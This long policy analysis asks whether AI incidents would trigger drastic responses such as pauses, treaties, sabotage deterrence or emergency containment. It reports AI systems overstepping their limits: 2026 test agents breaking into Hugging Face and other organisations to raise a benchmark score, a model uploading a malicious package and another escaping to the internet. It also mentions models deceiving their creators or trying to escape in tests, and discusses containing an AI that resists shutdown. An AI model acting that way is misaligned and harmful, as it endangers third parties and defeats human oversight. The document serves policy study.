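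People can blame AI for an attack without blaming its development. Anthropic responded to an AI-run hacking campaign in 2025 by arguing that the abilities used in the attack also make its models crucial for defence. If a hostile country carried out the attack during a crisis, people would direct most of their anger at that country. The argument for defence would weaken if AI kept failing to stop attacks, but people might put up with several bad years before giving up on it.

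In both examples, the culprit was human. If an AI system caused harm on its own, the public could blame only its developer and operator, so a backlash seems more likely. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an incident of this kind.

Even after a deadly incident, AI's role could be hard to see. One campaigner imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it decides they would be better off dead. The hospitals report the deaths at different times. One blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while their lawyers suggest other explanations. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, many people have made up their minds or lost interest.

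### What governments did after earlier disasters

The table below shows several of the best-known responses to disasters, with the time from the disaster to the decision.

| Disaster | Response | Time taken | Aimed at the cause? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | US nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect plants and improve training | 9 months | Yes | Yes |
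| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping afterwards | 5 months | No | Yes |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Italians voted against nuclear power | 18 months | Only partly | Yes, Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Yes | Yes |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | US government took over airport screening | 10 weeks | Yes | Yes |
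| Collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | US bank rescue fund | 18 days | No | Meant to be temporary |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation | 22 months | Largely | Partly, Congress weakened it in 2018 |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | German parliament voted to close all reactors by 2022 | 16 weeks | Only partly | Yes, the last closed in 2023 |
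| Covid-19, first US case in January 2020 | First US emergency funding law | 7 weeks | No | Meant to be temporary |

Governments can approve emergency spending quickly, while laws that reorganise an industry tend to take more than a year. An AI incident could therefore lead to money for cyber-defence within weeks, while a law on AI development could come much later. If AI systems were improving quickly, a delay of 22 months could be very dangerous.

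An earlier German government had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the drastic and permanent decision Germany made within 16 weeks of the Fukushima accident is less of an exception than it looks. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, suspended the extension three days after the accident began, and then returned to something close to the old plan. A large anti-nuclear movement had spent decades arguing for a phase-out.

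Fukushima had different effects outside Germany. American regulators approved two new reactors in February 2012, less than a year after the accident. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012 but later restarted some of them. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) concludes that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but don't create new policies by themselves. On this view, Fukushima led Germany to close its reactors only because so many Germans already wanted them closed.

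The 2008 financial crisis also helped people who had a plan. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency to protect borrowers, and Dodd-Frank created one. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress broke a long deadlock over oil pollution. These cases support the condition that someone has a policy ready when the incident happens.

However, the policy that is ready when a disaster happens may have little to do with it. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before September 11. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks, but the United States invaded Iraq 18 months later. The supplement presents this as a hopeful precedent, because politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence in the same way. But others could use the same disaster to ban foreign AI models, expand surveillance or give more money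 to a national AI project.

A drastic response can also be badly aimed. Chernobyl made people distrust nuclear power in general, although a flawed Soviet reactor design and Soviet mismanagement were largely to blame. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors that were not at risk from a similar tsunami, and then burned more coal than it would have otherwise. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded an institute that dealt with a real cause of the accident, since badly trained staff had misunderstood what the reactor was doing. This response was much less dramatic and probably better for safety.

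Whether a response lasts seems to depend partly on how easy it is to undo. A demolished reactor can't restart, and a government that closed its airport security agency would be blamed for the next hijacking. Financial rules cost banks money every year, so banks have a constant reason to lobby against them. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in 2023, when few voters were still thinking about the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The looser rules were not the only reason it failed.

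A pause in AI training would be more like the financial rules than the demolition of the reactors. It would cost companies money for as long as it lasted, but they could resume training as soon as governments let them.

### Disasters that changed little

Lists like this make disasters seem more likely to change policy than they are, because people remember the ones that did. A fairer test is to start with disasters and then check what governments did. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues tried this in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), which covered floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. They measured how frequent and severe the hazards were between 2007 and 2011, relative to each country's own history, and then checked whether each country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved in the following years.

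Researchers found almost no connection between how frequent or severe a country's hazards were and how much its policies improved. If anything, countries with unusually frequent or severe hazards made slightly less progress. Hazards killed almost three times as many people in Australia as its long-run average would suggest, and fewer than half as many in Canada, but policy barely changed in either country. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually deadly hazards, but Chile improved its policies greatly and Japan reported almost no change.

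The study is imperfect evidence about AI. Governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5, and a disaster might make officials more honest about their failings, which would hide some real improvement. The study also covers familiar hazards, whereas a country's first serious AI disaster would be new. But it is good evidence against assuming that a worse disaster brings a better response, so Ben needs a reason to expect AI to be different.

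Covid-19 is an even harder case for him. It killed roughly 15 to 35 million people, and hardly anyone could ignore it. Congress passed its first emergency law two days after a member introduced it. Yet DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the eleven Covid laws Congress enacted between March and August 2020 aimed to prevent another pandemic, though they expected larger reforms once the crisis receded. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the terms for sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them to a later annex. Governments have done little to clean indoor air or monitor wastewater for new diseases.

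Research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, according to the supplement, although the United States seemed ready to stop funding it. One might have expected governments to restrict the riskiest experiments as a precaution, since scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. The supplement says that only a small number of researchers do this work and that stopping it would have had few downsides. It adds that the issue may now be harder to deal with because it has become political, which suggests that a terrible warning shot can make a sensible policy less likely.

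### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2026 that all these comparisons are misleading. Politicians could usually wait for an oil spill or a bank failure before acting, because their own lives were not at stake. They may even have preferred to wait until the public forced them to act. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians. He thinks that if they understood this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power, whether or not a disaster had already happened.

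Krueger's best example is nuclear weapons. Governments recognised how destructive they would be before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, though they couldn't agree on the details. Krueger thinks most people aren't paying attention to AI or don't understand it, and that campaigns and smaller incidents can change that. He finds it grim that some people hope for a deadly accident instead.

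The response to September 11 gives his argument some support. The attackers hit the Pentagon and probably meant to hit the Capitol or the White House, and the government acted very quickly. Covid-19 is evidence against it. The disease put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, but neither country made preventing the next pandemic a top priority. Personal danger may prompt leaders to act mainly when they think an enemy is behind it.

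Nuclear weapons are also a worrying example, because taking them seriously at first meant building them. Physicists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the United States eventually responded by developing its own. This started an arms race with the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. The Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war in October 1962 and helped lead to the first treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test, in August 1963. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, asks whether shocks like Hiroshima lead to programmes of deterrence by default. If AI follows that pattern, convincing leaders that it is dangerous could make them want to get it first, as in the race model.

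*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), raises a different objection, that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

The ozone layer is a better example for Krueger. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible in September 1987, before the damage had caused a visible disaster. That response was fairly quick, dealt with the cause and lasted. It was also unusually easy, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, while nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligent AI that is equally powerful.

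The usual reply to Krueger is that people rarely act on an abstract danger, even when they have all the facts. Americans knew in the 1950s that the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons and a long-range missile, but most were not especially worried. Then in October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, a small, harmless satellite. Americans learned little from it that they couldn't have worked out already, but it made the danger feel real. Within a year, Congress passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

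Krueger can accept most of this, since Sputnik was not a disaster either. One person who replied to him thought people need something visceral but not necessarily real, and suggested detailed scenarios, films or video games. So both sides think something has to make the danger vivid, and they disagree only about whether argument and demonstrations can do that without anyone being hurt. Sputnik suggests they might, but it also led the United States to speed up rather than slow down.

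### Whether small incidents breed complacency

Small incidents could alarm people without killing many of them, but they might also teach people to stop worrying. Engineers saw that hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several early flights. None of those flights ended in disaster, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable, a process sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 a seal failed on the shuttle Challenger and all seven crew members died.

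The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects the same with AI. Around 2010, people sometimes said that the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025, AI models had done both in tests, and most people paid little attention. Each case was easy to dismiss because the model misbehaved only occasionally or in an artificial situation. When a later model tries harder, people will already be used to such reports, and they may have no chance to respond after the first competent attempt.

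Failed attempts can also look funny. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. It could not carry out the threats, and people soon made jokes and songs about it. People might also joke about a later system that made the same threats and could act on them.

But repeated incidents don't always have this effect. Flood research cited by DeLeo and colleagues found that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open as people gain experience of a problem. Air travel has become extremely safe partly because investigators study every crash closely. The supplement itself credits American regulators with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also show that the supplement's account of a collective shrug is no longer quite right.

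Crashes make flying safer because investigators find out what went wrong and make airlines fix it. Incidents are more likely to lead to complacency if a company can stop a problem from showing without understanding it, as AI developers often can by retraining a model. Learning would be more likely if independent investigators examined each serious AI incident and had the power to order changes.

Even large incidents might not convince people who start out sceptical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics said that a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.25%. Perhaps they would see such disasters as weak evidence of anything worse. Or perhaps they expected governments to respond strongly enough to keep the remaining risk low, in which case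 they agree with Ben.

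## The drastic responses available and how each would act on the risk

People alarmed enough by an incident to act can choose among several responses. Some give safety researchers more time or prevent companies from building dangerous systems. Others make racing less rewarding or physically interrupt a system that is already running. The table lists the main responses in rough order of severity. The times are approximate and assume that the people in charge already want to act.

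| Response | Who can order it | How soon it could begin | Main way it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withdraws a model or pauses training | Its chief executive or board | Hours or days | One fewer dangerous system |
| Several developers pause together | Their chief executives | Days or weeks | Less pressure to race |
| A government orders a stop or requires licences | A president, regulator or legislature | Days with existing legal powers, otherwise months or years | Fewer dangerous systems in that country |
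| States agree an international halt | National leaders, probably starting with the US and China | Months or years | Years or decades for safety research |
| A state sabotages a rival's project | Its leader | Days or months, depending on preparation | Interrupts the project and may deter others |
| Emergency containment of an AI system | Data centre operators, then governments | Minutes or days | Interrupts the system itself |

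### One developer stops

A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its customers within hours, without anyone's permission. This works only if the developer controls every copy. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), other people can keep running the model.

Withdrawing a product also does nothing about the AI systems that a developer uses internally. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI was running them internally.

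Pausing training goes further, because it delays the next model and gives staff time to find out what went wrong. The developer needs to set the rule for stopping in advance, since managers who decide during an incident have strong commercial reasons to call it minor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, letting both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause, and requiring the project to make a positive case for safety before moving to its next stage. The advice is for a single centralised project, but a company could also adopt it.

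A pause risks letting rivals catch up. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for four months and still be ahead, but an eight-month pause would let a rival overtake it. If that rival is more careless, the pause may increase the risk.

### Several developers stop together

If the leading developers all stop on the same day, none of them falls behind the others. They need a way to check that the others have stopped, and the pause has to include every developer close to the frontier. If three companies pause and a fourth is nine months behind, the fourth will catch up in nine months.

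AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests that companies could slow down in small steps once they all trusted the same independent risk assessments. Each would check that the others had also slowed down before slowing further. But the arrangement would be fragile, because any company could break it and restart the race.

Companies are hard to check while they can refuse access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic. A reader commenting on the proposals from AI Futures Project pointed out that such access is voluntary, so a company could cooperate while the findings were harmless and withdraw when they threatened its training plans. Another reader contrasted this with banking, where the law gives examiners access that banks can't refuse. A joint pause may therefore need some government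 help even if the companies agree to it.

### A government orders a stop

A government can bind every developer in its territory, including those that would not restrict themselves voluntarily. The simplest order that AI Futures Project proposes would require AI companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. The companies would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training. The order would have gaps, because companies could stockpile training data and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

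The group sees this as a stopgap until the government can introduce one of three longer-lasting measures.

One response would divide each AI company's computing power between different uses. For example, at least 70% could go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the 25%. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and give the results to its rivals.

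Another response would allow only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. This would slow the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones. The public would also usually have access to a model before its developer used it to build the next one. One reader objected that it would be hard to say when training ends, since developers keep adjusting their models.

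The most ambitious measure would work like a licence. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a company could continue only if its risk stayed below a limit. The group gives 1% a month as an example. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 40% after 17 months. The group accepts that this is enormous, but its example assumes that racing at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, so a licence could nearly halve the risk.

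Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to existential risk probabilities applies strongly here, because the law would make a company's future depend on such estimates. A government could also pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are cruder, but they apply to every company equally and are easier to check. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn of a related abuse, in which a government slows research at every company except a favourite.

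AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order AI companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. One reader replied that no existing law mentions limits on training and that courts have become hostile to new uses of emergency powers. The reader estimated that a new law and the detailed rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

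In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress rescued the banks within weeks but took nearly two years to reform them. The fastest responses use powers that officials already have. American regulators could order all civilian aircraft to land about an hour after the first crash on September 11, 2001, because they already controlled the airspace. If nobody has a similar power over AI training, creating one would be among the most useful things a legislature could do before an incident.

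A law may be hard to pass until then. In early 2025, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They were not optimistic about most of the measures and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. They answered more than a year before the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed.

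A national stop is also useful only for a limited time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a US-only pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. AI Futures Project estimates about a year. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they learn from the outputs of American models and use American algorithms.

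The US government could let its companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. A slowdown might even extend the American lead if companies used the time to improve their security, because China could otherwise steal the most powerful systems soon after American companies built them. But an order to stop training wouldn't by itself make companies improve their security.

### States agree an international halt

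A halt that covered every country could last much longer, because no developer could overtake the others by ignoring it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Abecassis work, has drafted a treaty that is the most detailed plan for such a halt. The draft has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, then bring in other countries with offers of security and access to AI, or with sanctions if necessary.

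The treaty would limit the total number of calculations used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit, so training a new model on even that scale would be illegal. People could keep using the models they already had.

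Governments could check this because training advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The treaty would have them find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to see how people used them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

Limits on computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 16 chips now would take a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The treaty would therefore also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, while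 allowing narrower work, such as on self-driving cars. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Restricting research and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligence could have more power than any government has ever had. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is a century away, the treaty would impose its restrictions for decades before anyone was close to building it.

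The treaty could also fail if a government ran a secret project or openly left the agreement. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a country that left could start training soon afterwards. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since rebuilding might take a decade, but it would take away AI that people already use. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

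Timing is a particular problem for anyone who, like Ben, expects an incident to produce the halt. The treaty mostly restricts training, so it works best if governments sign it before anyone has trained a dangerous system. But governments may learn from the incident that someone already has. They would then need to control how AI is run as well as how it is trained, which requires more intrusive inspections.

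The same applies once existing AI can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. According to Chan and colleagues, by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. A treaty negotiated after a serious incident may therefore have to be stricter than the draft.

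### A state sabotages a rival's project

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop might try to disable the rival's AI project, or threaten to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each country expects others to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive advantage, racing ahead becomes less attractive. The threat alone might slow development, even without an agreement or much trust between countries.

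This works only if a state can notice a dangerous project and disrupt it before the rival gains its advantage. If the rival needs eight months, a state that takes five months to notice and two to act is just in time. If AI begins to speed up AI research and the rival needs only four months, the same state is too late, so the threat could become unreliable when it matters most. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research, if recent estimates hold and nothing else gets in the way.

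Barnett and Scher point out that it also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their systems, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A country that fears sabotage will improve its defences or hide its projects, which weakens the threat.

The worst way sabotage could backfire is by starting a war, a risk Barnett and Scher rate as high in this scenario. After an AI incident, a frightened government might also mistake a rival's accident for an attack, or strike first because it believed the rival was close to winning. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments clarify in advance whether and how they would try to deter one another. To make deterrent threats dependable, countries might need to monitor one another so closely that the arrangement began to resemble a treaty, in which case it would make more sense to negotiate one.

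### Containing a system already outside human control

All these measures come too late for an AI system that has already escaped its developer's control. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the right emergency response depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it.

Thousands of AI agents might cause an accident by competing for electricity or money too quickly for people to keep up, even if none of them was trying to escape. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for such accidents, like the rules that suspend trading on a stock exchange during a crash. Circuit-breakers act faster than a committee could, and operators can reset them quickly, so a false alarm does limited damage. Companies and governments could install many of them now with little political difficulty.

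An AI system that resists needs a different response, because it may adapt to whatever people do. Governments would begin by monitoring the system closely and isolating particular machines. If that failed, they could shut down networks and data centres and, in the most extreme case, parts of the power supply. National leaders would have to authorise the more severe steps in advance or very quickly. Cutting power could itself be a catastrophe, because a long outage could interrupt food supplies and threaten everyone who depends on medical equipment.

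After containing the system, governments would also have to remove it. If they restored the networks while hidden copies remained, they would face the same threat again, after a shutdown that had done enormous harm.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three extreme measures that a country could in principle take quickly and alone against an AI system that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and the use of specialised AI against the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), RAND found that none of them was reliable and that all faced huge uncertainties and obstacles and could do catastrophic collateral damage. Anyone who relies on shutting down an AI system should therefore plan to do it while the system is still on a few known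 machines.

Gruetzemacher also recommends making society better able to withstand a shutdown, for example by protecting supplies of food and medicine. Leaders may be quicker to order a shutdown if they know it would do less harm. He thinks such measures are politically easier than pausing AI, which seems right, since they would help in other disasters too. He adds that safeguards based on physics and mathematics, such as switches that only people can operate, could allow recovery from otherwise hopeless situations. Nobody has been able to test such safeguards against an AI system much more capable than people.

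Even successful containment removes only one system, and the danger soon returns if its developer or another company is free to build the next one in the same way. Barnett and Scher therefore describe containment as the first step, followed by a short pause and then a long moratorium.

### What preparation adds

Officials can't respond to an incident they don't know about, so a duty to report incidents has to come first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several existing reporting rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter one for the United States.

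| Rule or proposal | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union's code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Union's code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
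| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens the developer's national security case | 24 hours |

In Ortega's scheme, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. The developer might argue, for instance, that the model can't help someone without specialist training to find and exploit flaws in software. If the model then helped such a person do this, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was harmed. A government agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

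That last power matters most for the long-term risk. An incident at one company would lead to repairs at all of them, as crash investigations do in aviation. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Ortega notes that governments could in principle extend it to internal systems.

A report is useful only if officials recognise which incidents are serious. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation even without harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The other criteria include the severity of the harm and whether it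 crosses borders.

Five of the ten cases met the criteria for escalation, including a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI. Two others led only to an alert, one of them a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. So a misbehaving agent might not count as an emergency even under a framework that experts designed to catch early warnings. That may be right for one minor case, but ignoring the tenth such case would be a mistake.

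Gomez and colleagues find larger gaps in existing laws. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, the thief may have had the model for months. The World Health Organization requires countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

SB 53 also judges each incident separately, whereas European rules for banks combine computer failures that share a cause. Combining AI incidents in the same way would help, because a hundred small incidents with the same cause could reveal more than one dramatic accident. For ongoing harm, such as psychological damage from chatbots, the researchers suggest that regulators set a normal range for the rate of harm and act when the rate rises above it. This could create some of the political pressure to act on gradual harm that a sudden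 disaster creates.

People can also use thresholds to commit to a response before they know whom it will hurt. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to state which dangerous abilities would trigger extra safety measures, and what those measures would be. American and European rules also call for developers to set out thresholds and safeguards, which may give negotiators a common starting point. China already has a four-phase emergency system, from prevention to recovery, and its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But its AI rules still mostly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophes.

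Thresholds that are too sensitive will cause disruptive false alarms and lose people's trust, but if they are too high, the alarm may come after the point of no return. One sensible compromise is to respond to uncertain signs with measures that are easy to carry out and reverse, and save the drastic ones for stronger evidence.

Preparation can make drastic measures less disruptive as well as faster. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research jobs, so that they don't have to switch off an entire data centre. Preparation could make an even larger difference to an international pause. Without it, AI Futures Project says, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips, because nobody could check what the chips were doing. If engineers had already developed a way to modify chips so that they could only run existing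 models, most of them could stay on. Leaders would probably be more willing to order a pause that kept hospitals' and businesses' software working.

Some of this work has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. IFP, an American policy research organisation, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. AI Futures Project wants the government to test its proposals on a small scale, for example by making companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to safety research. A trial would reveal loopholes while the stakes were still fairly low.

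### Short pauses and durable halts

Barnett and Scher use "short-term pause" for a pause of months to years, and "long-term moratorium" for one of years or longer. A short pause can be very useful if the cause of an incident is simple, such as a badly isolated test environment. Before the pause ends, the developer should have found the cause, fixed it and had someone independent check the fix. If the cause is that nobody knows how to control such systems, a few months won't be enough, and another measure has to follow the pause.

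Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might stop first and use its lead to negotiate a longer agreement with China. Stopping would be a large sacrifice, which would help convince China that the Americans took the danger seriously. On this plan, safety research during the first few months matters less than having inspectors and an agreement ready when the lead runs out. If they aren't ready, the United States will have to choose between falling behind and resuming the race.

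A pause can also do less than its length suggests if companies keep buying chips. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year and a developer is two years away from building a dangerous system. It stops training for two years, then resumes with four times as many chips. If progress depends only on the total amount of computing, the developer will finish about ten months after resuming. The two-year pause will have delayed the system by only ten months, and people will have ten months instead of two years to notice problems during the final stage.

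AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries that it could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. Its longer plan for an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent a sudden race using the stored chips. Limiting how many new chips companies could install during a halt would be a simpler precaution. Without such a measure, a long halt could end more dangerously than a short one.

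A halt must also last through changes of government and years in which nothing bad seems to happen. In the earlier example, alignment needs anything from zero to 20 years of research and competition leaves only two, so a one-year pause raises the chance of finishing in time from 10% to 15%. If governments instead agreed to a halt until researchers succeed, and it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the researchers would have about a 63% chance of finishing first, even if a collapse left no time for further research. If the chance of collapse were 20% a year, they would have only a 22% chance, little better than with the one-year pause.

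The example assumes that every year of research is equally useful, which is one of the main points in dispute. AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in development, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research. On that view, governments should save much of their slowdown for later. The project's members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would be clearly good or roughly neutral, but they agree it should begin by the time AI can do all the work of software engineers.

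Scher and colleagues think that relying on advanced AI to solve alignment is an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help might not be trustworthy and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that anyone can tell in advance when AI will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the best moment may miss it. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but want an agreement that can last for decades in case five years is too short.

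They suggest that governments lift the halt only when alignment researchers have been solving related problems for years and broadly agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Controls on misuse would have to be strong, and a cautious project under global monitoring would take over development. Governments could argue for years about whether researchers had met these demanding conditions.

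A halt might also have to end early. If leaders suspected that another country was secretly close to building superintelligence, they would have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and racing to build it themselves. Good inspections would reduce both the risk of a secret project and the risk that a false suspicion would end the halt.

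## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

AI companies tried several of the milder measures on themselves in the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations. Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the worst of these incidents hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. These incidents are still the closest thing to a test of Ben's view. If an almost harmless incident can bring about a drastic response, a deadly one probably can too. But a weak response to such an incident would be poor evidence of how governments would respond to a deadly one.

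### From the July break-ins to the November delay

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

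On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces these incidents back to April. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that one of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

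Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said that developers might have to slow down while society adapted. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

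Some people inside the companies thought this was far too little. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments to seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

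Eight days later, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws, and the company fixed them before it resumed.

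OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

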